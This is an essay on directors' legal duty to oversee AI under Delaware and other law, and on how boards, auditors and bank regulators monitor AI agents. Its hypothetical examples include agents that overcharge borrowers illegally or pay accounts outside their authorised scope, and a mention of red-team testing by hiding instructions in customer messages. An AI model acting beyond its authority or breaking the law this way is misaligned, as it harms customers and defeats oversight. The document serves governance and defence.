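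If a shareholder proves that the board heard nothing, it becomes harder to prove that the board ignored warnings. But directors cannot rely on ignorance as a defence, since it is also the best evidence that they never set up a reporting system. In August 2026, in *Giuliano v. Grenfell-Gardner*, McCormick (2026) refused to let the defendants seek judgment without a trial on whether they had "utterly failed", because the facts were in dispute. She let them seek it only on whether part of the case was filed too late.

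Boeing's directors have had both outcomes from the same judge. After two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Zurn let oversight claims against the directors proceed in 2021, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The settlement brought Boeing $237.5 million and several reforms, including a board committee for aerospace safety. Shareholders sued again after a panel called a door plug blew off another 737 MAX at 15,000 feet in January 2024. The panel came off because workers had removed four bolts for a repair and not put them back.

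By then the board discussed safety at every meeting, and the new committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. The shareholders took 95 pages to describe the reports that directors had received, and called dozens of them red flags. Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026, agreeing with the defendants that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is". Many of the reports concerned business risks, such as an inexperienced workforce. Some mentioned letters from the aviation regulator but not what the letters were about, and others were unrelated to the missing bolts.

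Zurn was generous to the directors about a recurring compliance problem at Boeing, where workers sometimes certified a manufacturing step as complete when they should not have. Management reported the problem as a compliance risk in 2022 and described its work to fix it. In 2023 it reported that the problem had stayed steady since 2021 and that its efforts had not yet meaningfully improved it. Zurn saw this as a continuing risk that managers were working on, which did not require the board to step in. On that reasoning, directors can hear about the same breach two years in a row without acting in bad faith, as long as management brings them a credible plan each time.

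The comparison between Teligent and Boeing is imperfect because the two claims faced different pleading standards. Teligent's bankruptcy administrator sued directly for the company, so he only had to plead a "reasonably conceivable" claim. Boeing's shareholders sued derivatively, on the company's behalf, and had to plead specific facts from the start. The Teligent claim might have failed under that stricter standard, although the Blue Bell claim met it, and Blue Bell's board was similarly uninformed.

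Courts occasionally let red-flag claims proceed. In early 2026 McCormick let one proceed against directors and officers of the property brokerage eXp World Holdings over their response to reports of sexual misconduct (Akin, *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support*, 2026).

### Which officers must answer

The Court of Chancery held in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers also owe a duty of oversight, within their own areas of responsibility. In the Teligent case, it let claims proceed against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer, who were responsible for FDA compliance and had allegedly failed to report problems they knew about. It dismissed the claims against the chief financial officer because FDA compliance was not a core part of his job.

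For an AI agent, the officer at risk is therefore the one whose job covers it. This gives companies an incentive not to put anyone clearly in charge of the agent, since a shareholder may then have no officer to blame. But the directors would be worse off, because the lack of a responsible officer would support the claim that they had no reporting system.

### What AI changes

No Delaware court appears to have ruled yet on a claim that directors failed to oversee AI. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026), lawyers at WilmerHale, wrote in May 2026 that none had, and lawyers at Akerman still knew of no final decision in June, when Law360 published their article *Operational AI Washing*.

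In *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, law professor Pierluigi Matera argues that AI changes how directors prove their good faith but not the legal standard, which he expects courts to keep. He focuses mostly on AI that monitors the company for the board, such as software that screens transactions for fraud or sorts employees' complaints. Such software affects which problems the directors hear about.

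Matera reasons that directors are not in bad faith if the software misses a problem, because they cannot consciously ignore a warning that never appeared. They may be in bad faith if they learn that the software itself is failing and do nothing. Suppose a bank's monitoring model normally flags 200 suspicious payments a month, and the number falls to 20 while enquiries from regulators increase. The directors don't need to understand the model to see that the two trends conflict. Matera regards such a conflict as a red flag about the monitoring, even if no one has yet found an illegal payment.

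Directors may rely in good faith on officers and experts, but Matera warns in *Algorithmic Oversight* that they must reconsider that reliance from time to time. He recommends making a named manager responsible for each important system, reporting regularly to the board on its performance, and giving staff a way to pass bad news upwards. He also thinks that AI systems will provide courts with more detailed records, which could help either side in a lawsuit.

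Those records may be less useful than he hopes. Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis (2026) point out in *How Delaware Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* that it is often hard to tell why an AI system behaved as it did, even after an incident. A log can list every loan a system approved without showing why it approved them.

Matera is very likely right about the standard, since the Delaware Supreme Court has repeatedly confirmed it and nothing about AI gives the court a reason to abandon it. But in practice the standard is harder to separate from the evidence than he suggests. If most boards begin to record discussions of AI in their minutes, a judge will be more suspicious of a board whose minutes contain none, and directors will have to do more to avoid liability under the same standard.

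The law firm Akin is more worried for directors. It thinks companies are adopting AI so quickly that even well-governed ones may lack the minimum reporting system, though it does not dispute the standard. It considers a patchwork of departmental checks insufficient without a company-wide view of AI risk. Akin also notes that AI regulation is fragmented and gives boards no baseline they can be confident of meeting.

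Akin's concern about the pace of adoption is reasonable, and the Teligent ruling supports it. But the lack of regulation probably lowers directors' risk of liability, rather than raising it as Akin fears. Zurn's opinion makes legal violations the core of an oversight claim. Where no law governs what an AI system does, its failures are therefore mostly business risks, and Delaware judges have not held directors liable for those.

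### A lender whose agent breaks the law

A hypothetical case shows how the test might work. An online lender incorporated in Delaware uses an AI agent to approve small loans and set their interest rates. For six months the agent charges some borrowers more than their state's legal maximum. The lender has to refund them and pay a large penalty, and a shareholder wants the directors to cover the cost.

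Suppose first that nobody has to report to the board on lending compliance. A compliance manager notices the overcharging in the second month and tells the head of lending, who decides to wait. The directors learn of it from a newspaper. The shareholder has no red-flag claim against them, because they saw no warning. Her reporting-system claim is strong, because lending is the company's whole business and the board let managers decide what to tell it, as Teligent's board did. She could also sue the head of lending if he is an officer.

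The result could change if the board received regular reports on lending law that happened not to mention the agent. The directors would then have a reporting system with a gap in it, which is far from an utter failure. They do not need a separate report on AI if the ordinary compliance report should have caught the problem.

Now suppose that a board committee receives quarterly compliance reports. The first mentions 40 complaints about interest rates and a plan to correct the agent. According to the next, the correction has helped but some overcharging continues. The agent has broken the law for just as long and cost just as much, but the claim would probably fail because the reports resemble those Boeing's board received about false certifications.

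The outcome could be the opposite if the second report includes a plain warning that the overcharging is illegal, and the directors still leave the agent running until the end of the year because the loans are profitable. They would then have knowingly broken the law for money, and the business judgment rule does not cover a decision to do that. In a similar case in 2011, the Court of Chancery found it conceivable that the leaders of the mining company Massey Energy, who had allegedly flouted safety law to cut costs, had acted in bad faith.

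The lender would owe the borrowers the same refund in every version, because it is responsible for its agent, much as Air Canada was for its chatbot. The oversight test only determines whether the directors must reimburse the lender.

### From company records to a lawsuit

A shareholder rarely knows at first what the board heard. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets her inspect the company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. Since an amendment in March 2025, she can mostly inspect only formal records, including minutes and the materials directors received for their decisions. To get more, she generally has to show a compelling need, unless the company failed to keep the minutes it should have.

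This would be a serious obstacle in a case about an AI agent. At this stage, she usually couldn't get the logs of the agent's actions or the engineers' messages about it. She could find out what the board was told, which matters most for the test, but would have much more trouble learning what managers knew and didn't tell the board.

A shareholder also can't easily fill the gap with documents from another lawsuit. Boeing's shareholders wanted to use documents that the company had handed over in a federal case, but Vice Chancellor Zurn refused, according to Today's General Counsel's *Delaware Court Blocks Discovery to Support Demand Futility in Boeing Suit*. They had to plead their case from the Section 220 records alone. In Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Reaffirms Bar Against Discovery to Plead Demand Futility*, the defendants' lawyers note that the shareholders had conceded that those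 records gave them "more than enough information".

The same records then helped to defeat them by showing an attentive board. Partly for this reason, Nelles, Traps and Engebretson-Schooley recommend detailed board records in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*. Their firm represents Boeing and the directors, but the advice fits the ruling. In *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing*, Larkin, Bookout and Bannon also attribute the dismissal to records of a board engaged in the company's essential operations.

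The claim belongs to the company, so after the inspection the shareholder must ask the board to pursue it (a *demand*) or give specific reasons why asking would be futile. To show futility, she usually argues that at least half of the directors could not judge the request impartially because they would probably be liable themselves. She therefore has to make much of her case before the court will hear it, and Boeing's shareholders failed at this stage. If she succeeds, she can bring a *derivative suit*, but any damages go to the company and she benefits only through the value of her shares.

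Shareholders of companies incorporated outside Delaware may not be able to bring the same claim. Washington State, where Microsoft is incorporated, has not decided whether to recognise it. In December 2025 the state's Court of Appeals declined to decide the question in a case about labour practices at Starbucks, and dismissed the suit because the shareholders had not shown that asking the board to sue would be futile. The law firm Beresford Booth thinks Washington's statutes may require intentional or knowing misconduct, which could be even harder to prove than bad faith in Delaware.

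British law is stricter with careless directors. Directors owe the company reasonable care, skill and diligence under the Companies Act 2006, and the company's articles cannot exempt them from liability for negligence. The board that neglected to ask about its refund agent could therefore be liable in Britain even without bad faith, though a shareholder needs the court's permission to continue a derivative claim.

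### The first derivative suits over AI

The derivative suits over AI so far concern how companies trained their models. On 24 April 2026, a shareholder of the software company Adobe sued 14 of its current and former directors and officers in federal court in California, including Shantanu Narayen, who the shareholder says stepped down as chief executive in March. According to The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability, the shareholder alleges that Adobe trained its SlimLM models, which help users with documents on mobile devices, on a dataset containing hundreds of thousands of pirated books. The executives allegedly knew this and chose to seek forgiveness later rather than approval first. Authors and other copyright holders have sued Adobe, and the shareholder blames the directors for the resulting liability and for a fall of more than 25 percent in the share price.

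This claim is closer to Massey than to Blue Bell because the shareholder accuses the directors of knowingly approving or permitting unlawful conduct. It depends heavily on whether the training was unlawful. It must also overcome the demand requirement and the business judgment rule, which The D&O Diary calls formidable defences.

A shareholder of Alphabet, Google's parent company, has since filed a similar suit, alleging that the directors ignored warnings about unlawful training on creative works, images and voice recordings (Eslinger, 2026, *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags*). In both cases the shareholders rely on lawsuits that others had already brought against the company. The D&O Diary expects privacy, discrimination and injury claims to lead to shareholder suits in the same way. A derivative suit over an AI agent that exceeded its authorised scope would probably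 also follow a suit by a customer or regulator.

### False statements about AI

If a company misleads shareholders about its AI, they can sue under federal securities law without meeting the oversight test. The law covers false or misleading statements that affected the price of their shares, and any damages go to the shareholders rather than the company. The SEC can also bring its own cases, as it did in January 2025 against Presto Automation, which sold restaurants a voice system for taking drive-through orders. Presto had claimed that the system eliminated the need for human order-takers, but the SEC found that people had to help with the vast majority of orders. Presto agreed to an order to stop such violations and paid no fine.

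Presto exaggerated how much its AI could do alone, whereas investors in CVS Health accuse that company of concealing how far its profits depended on AI. In August 2026 a federal judge in New York narrowed their case but let them pursue claims over "actionable half-truths" about the effects of the company's AI use, according to Varona's *CVS Must Face Investor Claims Over AI Use Omissions* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) describes a Delaware ruling by McCormick that a company may be liable for fraud if it attracts investment by presenting an AI product as working when it is not.

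A company that tells investors how it controls its AI gives them more statements to challenge. In December 2025, an advisory committee to the SEC recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI. If a company says that a person approves every large payment its AI agent makes, but engineers have turned off the approval step, investors can challenge that statement as false without showing that the board lacked a reporting system.

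The Boeing litigation suggests that securities suits may be easier to bring than oversight claims. In September 2024 a federal court refused to dismiss a securities suit that followed the door-plug accident, and that suit was still pending when Zurn dismissed the oversight claims almost two years later.

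## How boards organise their oversight of AI

Delaware's duty of oversight requires directors to have a reporting system but lets them decide how to design it. Most boards oversee AI through a structure they already had. Some keep this oversight with the full board, while others assign it to a committee, a small group of directors that studies a subject in more depth and reports back to the rest.

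### Where boards put AI

The full board is the natural place to decide whether an AI system is worth its risks, because it considers savings, customers and competition together. But it meets about seven times a year and has little time for AI alongside its other business. According to Protiviti's *Only 26% of Directors Discuss AI at Every Board Meeting* (2026), which covers 772 directors and senior executives, most boards do not discuss AI at every meeting. Those that do probably talk more about strategy than about any single system, such as a refund agent.

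*Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, a memorandum from the accounting firm EY (Henderson and Smith, 2026), reports that most S&P 500 companies have widened the job of an existing committee to cover AI, usually the audit committee. This committee, which oversees the accounts and the auditors who check them, is used to asking for proof that a control works. It can also send internal auditors to check a system instead of relying on the managers who run it. It is less likely to notice harm that doesn't affect the accounts. For example, an AI customer-service agent could give wrong advice to 3,000 people at almost no cost to the company that quarter.

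A common worry is that audit committees already have too much to do. In EY's review of Fortune 100 companies, *Cyber and AI oversight disclosures* (Niemann, 2025), 78 percent of the companies had also given the audit committee responsibility for cybersecurity. That figure doesn't measure how well the committees handle their work, and nobody seems to have measured whether AI gets less attention from a busy audit committee than it would elsewhere. Niemann found that when another committee oversees AI, companies more often write that responsibility into its charter and describe it in more detail, so some audit committees may simply have had AI added to their list of risks. Teligent, where no committee covered drug compliance, shows why the responsibility should be in writing.

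Technology committees are less common, but Henderson and Smith find that the share of S&P 500 boards with one rose from 10 percent in 2018 to 17 percent in 2026. Such a committee can follow technical questions, such as how much the company depends on one supplier's model. But PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) describes these committees as overseeing the "transformation effort", and directors who spend their meetings urging a faster rollout may be slow to ask for a pause. A risk committee, by contrast, works with limits and breaches, so it will notice an agent that exceeds its authorised scope but may not hear what the company loses by restricting the agent.

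A separate AI committee has the most time for the subject. Only 6 percent of boards had one, according to National Association of Corporate Directors figures cited in Axios' *AI gaps in the boardroom are becoming a reputational risk* (2026). But AI is rarely a separate business, so responsibility for it can be unclear. If a lending agent overcharges borrowers, the AI committee may leave the problem to the compliance committee, which may assume that the AI committee is handling it. A separate committee makes more sense where AI is the product, and some developers have safety committees of this kind.

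At the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, the full board has primary oversight of AI, the audit committee looks at AI in finance and accounting, and another committee looks at AI in classified programmes, according to *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses*, an analysis for Glass Lewis (Wenger, 2026). This arrangement would suit most companies that use AI better than a single AI committee, because directors who already understand an activity also see the AI used in it. One committee still has to keep the full list of systems, or some will have no overseer. Lockheed faced no AI shareholder proposals, more likely because proponents mostly target technology companies than because of its thorough disclosure, the possible explanation Wenger suggests.

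### What companies disclose

Estimates of the share of US boards that oversee AI range from 8 to 54 percent, depending on which companies the researchers count and what they accept as oversight. ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) gives a much wider count than the Glass Lewis and EY figures. *Cybersecurity & AI Disclosure Practices & Trends* (Morrison, 2025) adds detail to EY's Fortune 100 numbers. In *Enhancing AI Governance*, a paper from the research institute of the index provider MSCI, Tufford, Ponder and Mahmood looked for AI experts on boards in developed markets.

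| Companies | Date | Disclose board oversight of AI | Name a committee | Have a director with AI expertise | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 100 | 2025 | 54% | 34% | – | Wenger |
| 80 of the Fortune 100 | Filings to July 2025 | 48% | About 40% | 35% | Niemann; Morrison |
| S&P 500 | 2026 | – | – | 37% | Henderson and Smith |
| 3,048 US companies of all sizes | January 2026 | 8% | – | 16% | ISS |
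| 1,120 large and mid-sized companies | June 2025 | – | – | 25% | Tufford and colleagues |

(Wenger reports that 63 percent of the companies with disclosed oversight named a committee, which is 34 percent of all those in the index.)

European companies disclose more. *2026 Proxy Season Global Trends* (Castro, Çelikmen and colleagues, 2026) found that around seven in ten large European companies have board oversight of AI.

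These figures are based on what companies write, which can change faster than what they do. In Niemann's sample, the share of companies that mentioned AI risk as part of the board's work rose from 16 to 48 percent in a year. Most companies that added AI to their directors' biographies did so for people already on the board. Those directors may have learned a great deal about AI in the meantime, but some of the reported growth in expertise probably comes from rewording their biographies. Niemann's examples of AI experience range from developing AI software to holding a certificate in AI ethics.

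The figures can also understate oversight. A bank whose compliance committee hears about its lending agent every quarter may never use the words "AI oversight" in a public document. Companies have more reason to disclose AI risks than to describe their controls, because a risk warning helps to protect them when investors sue, while a description of controls can be used against them. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that 83 percent of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk in 2025. In the same year, a little over 20 percent identified AI as a matter for board oversight, according to ISS figures in JD Supra's *ISS Identifies Early Trends in 2026 Proxy Season* (2026).

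### Directors with AI expertise

PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), which covers about 600 directors of US public companies, found that 71 percent wanted their board to strengthen its AI skills. But only 27 percent rated specialised expertise of any kind as very important in their next director, compared with 81 percent for fit with the board's culture.

A board can also recruit an expert and then make little use of her. Tufford and colleagues counted an expert as "integrated" only if she was independent, had or could expect a financial stake in the company, sat on fewer than four boards, and held a committee seat or another role with influence. By mid-2025, a quarter of the companies had an AI expert on the board, but only 14 percent had an integrated one. Experts most often failed the influence criterion. The test is still fairly formal, since a director can sit on a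 committee for years without asking difficult questions.

Tufford and colleagues also warn that the other directors may defer to the expert instead of checking for themselves. Many boards appear to be exposed to this risk. In the five sectors where AI-skilled directors are most common, about two-thirds of the boards with any such director have only one, according to the ISS figures. A director who has spent her career building AI systems may be good at judging whether a refund agent will work but no better than her colleagues at judging how much money it should control.

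### The missing evidence on failures

Studies linking a board's structure or expertise to fewer AI failures are hard to find, although some may exist. Hudson (2024), in *Industry Exposure to Artificial Intelligence, Board Network Heterogeneity*, noted a lack of research on how boards and technology together affect a company's risk. One obstacle is that companies seldom publish their AI failures, so researchers have no reliable list to compare with board structure and expertise.

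The closest evidence on whether board membership affects AI failures is a 2025 study of misconduct in general by Hasija and others, cited by Tufford and colleagues. It found less misconduct at companies whose lead independent director had relevant expertise, independence, motivation and enough time. This gives some reason to consider who sits on the board, but the study did not measure AI failures.

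Researchers have more often studied financial performance, with mixed results. MIT CISR, a research centre on information systems, found no significant link between financial performance and "digitally savvy" boards under its 2019 definition, which it then revised to include newer technologies such as AI. Axios reports a more recent MIT finding that companies with AI-literate directors had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points above their peers'. In Protiviti's survey, 63 percent of organisations with high returns on AI discussed it at every board meeting, compared with 13 percent of those with low returns. Protiviti treats regular board oversight as a cause of success, but success could as easily lead to more board discussion, because managers are happy to present good results. A company can also profit from an AI system that it does not adequately control.

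### From the board's sentence to a number

The case for better reporting therefore has to rest on how it would work, starting with the board's risk appetite. Suppose a retailer's board writes: "We will accept only small losses from refunds that AI pays without human approval." Nobody can tell when the company has breached that sentence, because nobody knows what "small" means. The company could make it checkable in four steps:

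1. The board puts a sum on "small". It chooses $1 million a year in wrong refunds, or $250,000 a quarter. The directors should choose this figure themselves, since the managers whose budgets benefit from the agent have a reason to pick a high one.
2. The finance department compares the sum with the money the agent handles. The agent pays 500,000 refunds a quarter at an average of $40, or $20 million in all. The board's limit is 1.25 percent of that.
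3. Internal auditors can't check half a million refunds by hand, so they examine 2,000 chosen at random. If wrong refunds are about the same size as the others, an agent exactly at the board's limit would produce about 25 wrong refunds in the sample.
4. The auditors allow for luck. An agent exactly at the limit would still show 20 or fewer wrong refunds nearly one time in five. It would show 16 or fewer only about 4 percent of the time, so the company sets its threshold at 16.

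The board's sentence has become a rule that the auditors must report to the committee if they find more than 16 wrong refunds in a sample of 2,000. An agent that loses $160,000 a quarter, well within the board's limit, would still exceed this threshold in about four quarters out of ten. A larger sample would produce fewer false alarms but take more of the auditors' time.

The company needs an hourly cap on total refunds to catch a sudden flood in time. The cap could be, say, $25,000, which is almost three times what the agent pays in an average hour. If the agent stops at the cap until a person restarts it, a flood would use up a tenth of the quarter's allowance before somebody looked. A quarterly sample would not catch the flood in time, and a ceiling of $200 on each refund would not limit the total, because 10,000 wrong refunds of $50 would cost $500,000 without any of them reaching the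 ceiling.

This method suits financial losses. But a board can't set an acceptable level of lawbreaking, so auditors should report every violation they find.

### A useful quarterly report

Managers usually decide what goes into the board's papers, as they did at Teligent, and a manager who runs an AI system will not always volunteer its worst figures. A board can reduce this problem by fixing the list of figures in advance and having internal audit supply some of them. The retailer's report might look like this:

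| Figure | Last quarter | This quarter | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems in use (high / medium / low risk) | 3 / 11 / 52 | 4 / 11 / 60 | – |
| High-risk systems without an independent test | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong refunds in the audit sample of 2,000 | 12 | 19 | 16 |
| Incidents (unresolved after 30 days) | 5 (0) | 7 (2) | (0) |
| Refunds that staff reviewed and changed | 4.0% | 1.1% | – |
| Times the agent reached its hourly cap | 0 | 3 | – |
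| Open audit findings (overdue) | 4 (0) | 5 (2) | (0) |

The most worrying figure here is the share of reviewed refunds that staff changed, which has no limit. It fell sharply. Because auditors found more errors than before, the fall probably means that reviewers have begun to approve refunds without reading them, rather than that the agent has improved. A director without technical training can see this if both figures are on the same page. She would also ask why a new high-risk system went into use before anyone had tested it.

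PwC's sample list for boards has some of the same figures, including the share of high-risk systems that pass testing and the number of significant incidents that staff escalate to senior leadership, but not how often staff override the AI. A count of zero incidents could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody escalated it. Few boards seem to get reports of this quality. According to PwC, only 18 percent of directors rate the information they receive linking AI outcomes, risks and business performance as good or excellent.

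Quarterly reports are often enough for the board to follow trends. A few systems can cause a large loss within a day, so the board also needs a faster way to learn of problems with them.

### News that cannot wait

Brown (2026), in *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, recommends written thresholds for reporting AI incidents to the board, so that ambiguous failures do not slip past. The obvious threshold is a sum of money, but it misses some of the most important cases. Suppose the retailer's agent sends $30 to a supplier's account that it should not be able to reach. The loss is trivial, yet it proves that a limit the board relies on does not work. The retailer might therefore require a call to the committee's chair on the same day if:

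- the agent acts outside its authorised scope, whatever the amount;
- staff try to stop the agent and fail;
- somebody has good reason to think that the agent has broken the law;
- a single failure costs more than $25,000, or a tenth of the quarter's allowance.

The company should also name a person to decide doubtful cases, preferably not the manager who runs the agent. Brown recommends rehearsing with an invented incident, which would show whether that person knows whom to call outside working hours.

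Some directors want more continuous information. In Corporate Board Member's *What Directors Think 2026* (2026), 53 percent said they don't often receive real-time data between meetings. For AI agents, a live feed would probably help directors less than a short list of triggers. The retailer's agent pays about 5,500 refunds a day, which is too many for a part-time director to keep watching.

### Reports that AI has written or filtered

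PwC found that 40 percent of directors used AI in their oversight role in 2026, up from 35 percent a year earlier. Birchall (2026), in *Bots in the boardroom*, reports that boards use it to summarise board papers and rehearse meetings, often without a formal policy. In April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies listed in London, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its boardroom work. Much of the enthusiasm in Birchall's article comes from companies that sell such software to boards.

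Summaries can weaken oversight by leaving out the one unusual item. Suppose the retailer's staff record 240 incidents in a quarter, most of them minor, and one is the $30 payment to the supplier. A manager uses AI to condense the incidents for the risk department, the risk department uses AI to condense its report for the board, and a director asks an AI tool for the main points of a 400-page pack. If each summary keeps an important item nine times out of ten, the director will see the payment about 73 percent of the time. The real odds could be worse, because a $30 loss looks unimportant to anyone who doesn't know what the limit was for.

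People who write summaries also leave things out, sometimes on purpose, but a director can ask a manager why he omitted the payment and hold him responsible for the answer. Mark Freebairn of the recruitment firm Odgers, whom Birchall interviewed, doubts that directors can test an algorithm's output and fears that it could become a new source of groupthink. The risk is greater if every director reads a summary from the same tool, because none of them will have seen what it left out.

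The law may also treat the two kinds of summary differently. Directors have some legal protection when they rely on officers' reports, but it is unclear whether a Delaware court would extend it to a summary that a director made with her own software.

Freebairn's objection is strongest against AI that gives advice. A company can test a summary by comparing it with the original, and internal auditors could do this for a sample of board papers each year. The retailer could also copy the figures in its quarterly report straight from the system's records, and give directors the original text of the few most serious incidents. AI would still save directors time on the remaining several hundred pages. It could also help with oversight, for example by searching the full pack for breaches missing from the managers' summary.

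## How internal risk functions check AI systems

A board can oversee an AI system only if someone inside the company has tested it, recorded the results and had the power to object. Under the three lines model, companies split this work so that the people who benefit from a system are not its only judges.

### Who does what

The business unit that uses an AI system and the engineers who build and run it are responsible for its risks. At a bank with an AI agent for customer service, the head of customer service is accountable for what the agent tells customers, much as she is for what her staff tell them. Risk and compliance staff write the rules for AI systems, check the unit's claims about the agent, and can delay its launch. Internal auditors then check whether the unit and the risk staff have done their jobs.

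Internal auditors normally have no vote on whether to launch an AI system, because they would later have to audit their own decision. Their influence comes from whom they report to. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, describe internal audit as reporting directly to the board and say it should have unrestricted access to the company's information. For example, an auditor who finds that the head of customer service ignored a rule can tell the directors without her permission.

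AI makes it harder to keep the people who check a system separate from the people who build it. The few employees who understand how language models fail often work on the team building the AI agent. If the risk department borrows them to test it, they end up assessing their colleagues' work. If the company buys its model, the people who know most about it work for the vendor, which is outside the three lines of defence.

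### One agent from registration to retirement

Suppose the bank buys an agent that runs on a vendor's language model. For the first six months the agent drafts replies to customers' questions about fees, and staff read each draft before sending it. After that, the bank wants it to answer customers directly and to refund fees of up to $50. The bank might check the agent as follows:

| Step | Resulting document | Who can say no |
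|---|---|---|
| Registration | Inventory entry and purpose statement | Risk staff, if the entry is incomplete |
| Risk rating | Rating with reasons | Risk staff, who can raise the rating that the business unit proposes |
| Independent testing | Validation report | Testers who did not build the agent |
| Approval | Approval record with conditions and an expiry date | Risk committee or a senior risk officer |
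| Monitoring | Performance reports and incident log | Head of customer service or risk staff, who can suspend the agent |
| Change | Change record, with a new rating and new tests if needed | Whoever approved the original use |
| Retirement | Closure record | Risk staff, until engineers have withdrawn all access |

The *AI inventory* is the company's list of its AI systems. All the later checks depend on it, because staff can't rate or test a system they don't know about. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, covered most of these steps in a framework published for its examiners on 4 November 2026. Following an executive order, the OCC (2026) calls AI "super intelligence" throughout, but the term includes ordinary chatbots. *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026), a guide by the law firm Mayer Brown,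 explains that an inventory entry might link each use of AI to its owner, provider, permissions, deployment status, monitoring and fallback arrangements.

The purpose statement should set limits that somebody can test. For example, a tester can check the limit "may read the account of the customer who wrote, and no other" by asking the fee agent about a different customer's account. "Helps customers with fees" is too vague to test. The OCC adds that a bank may treat activity outside the approved purpose as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable. If the fee agent gave a customer accurate advice about a mortgage, the bank would still need to find out why the agent was discussing mortgages.

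A system's risk rating determines how much testing it gets, which gives the business unit a reason to propose a low one. The OCC's example method has four tiers and bases the rating on seven factors. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists them: the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, its effect on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, how well the bank can explain its outputs, and where the system came from. Because technical sophistication is not a factor, a simple program that can start payments may deserve a higher rating than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* notes that the method has no compulsory scoring formula and no fixed controls for each tier.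 Two careful banks could therefore rate the same agent differently.

Next, people who did not build the agent test it. If they ask it 300 realistic questions about fees and find no wrong answers, they can be fairly confident only that the error rate is below 1 percent, because an agent that gets one answer in 100 wrong would still pass this test about 5 percent of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). If the agent handles 40,000 conversations a month, it could still give almost 400 wrong answers. The testers should also try to make it misbehave, for example by hiding an instruction in a customer's message.

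An approval can come with conditions, such as requiring staff to read every draft, and it can lapse after a year. Once the agent is in use, the bank compares its performance with the test results. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that monitoring may need to cover both average performance and rare events that could do serious harm. For example, an agent's average performance could improve every month while it still occasionally showed one customer another customer's balance.

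After six months the bank wants the agent to answer customers and pay refunds. The model is the same, but the old approval is no longer enough because it relied on a person reading every draft. Steptoe observes that a change in an agent's authority can alter its risk even if the underlying model doesn't change. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the OCC's examples put messages an agent sends to customers on its own initiative in the second-highest tier. The testers now have to check refunds as well as answers.

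The bank could easily miss such a change if it came in small steps. Staff might first get a button that approves ten drafts at once, and then a setting that sends a draft automatically if nobody objects within a minute. Neither looks like a new system, but together they remove the person whose presence justified the low rating. The bank can guard against this by listing in advance the changes that require a new rating, including any change in who reads the output or what the agent can alter.

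Companies are probably most tempted to skip the retirement step, since no customer is waiting for it. Engineers have to close the agent's accounts and end the vendor's access to the bank's data, while compliance staff keep the records that later complaints might require. If the agent's account stays open, an attacker who gets the password can still use the account to pay refunds.

### What the bank rules cover in 2026

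Banks followed most of these steps long before they had AI agents. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued joint guidance on *model risk management*, which bankers know by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It dealt with the losses a bank can suffer when it relies on a faulty model or misuses a sound one. A typical model estimates how many borrowers will default. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), the third main federal bank regulator, adopted the guidance in 2017 (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026).

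On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) keeps the principle of "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who know the subject, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get changes made. It also keeps *validation*, which means checking whether a model performs as expected and where its limits lie. Validators examine whether the model's design makes sense, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and review the results of ongoing monitoring.

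Comparing predictions with outcomes works well for a loan default model. If the model predicted that 2 percent of loans would default and 3 percent did, the error is obvious. An AI agent's advice about a fee cannot be checked against a number in this way, so validators must first decide what counts as a correct answer and then have someone read the replies.

A footnote in the revised guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents as "novel and rapidly evolving". Other kinds of AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores payments for fraud, remain in scope. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Examiners will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model risk management leads to unsafe practices or a breach of law.

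The definition of a model leaves another gap because it covers complex quantitative methods but excludes software that follows fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. A program that pays refunds by a few such rules therefore falls outside the guidance, even if a mistake in them could cost more than a slightly inaccurate model for predicting defaults. The OCC's November framework handles this better because it starts from what a system can do and how much harm it could do.

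Supervisors still oversee banks' use of AI agents, although the guidance excludes them. In May, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, Michelle Bowman, said she expected other risk-management practices to support the adoption of generative AI and agents, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. By June, examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in higher-risk areas such as lending and sanctions screening. An unnamed source in CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* said AI came up in every bank examination. In October, Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reported that all three agencies were asking how banks limit their agents, shut them down and track their decisions.

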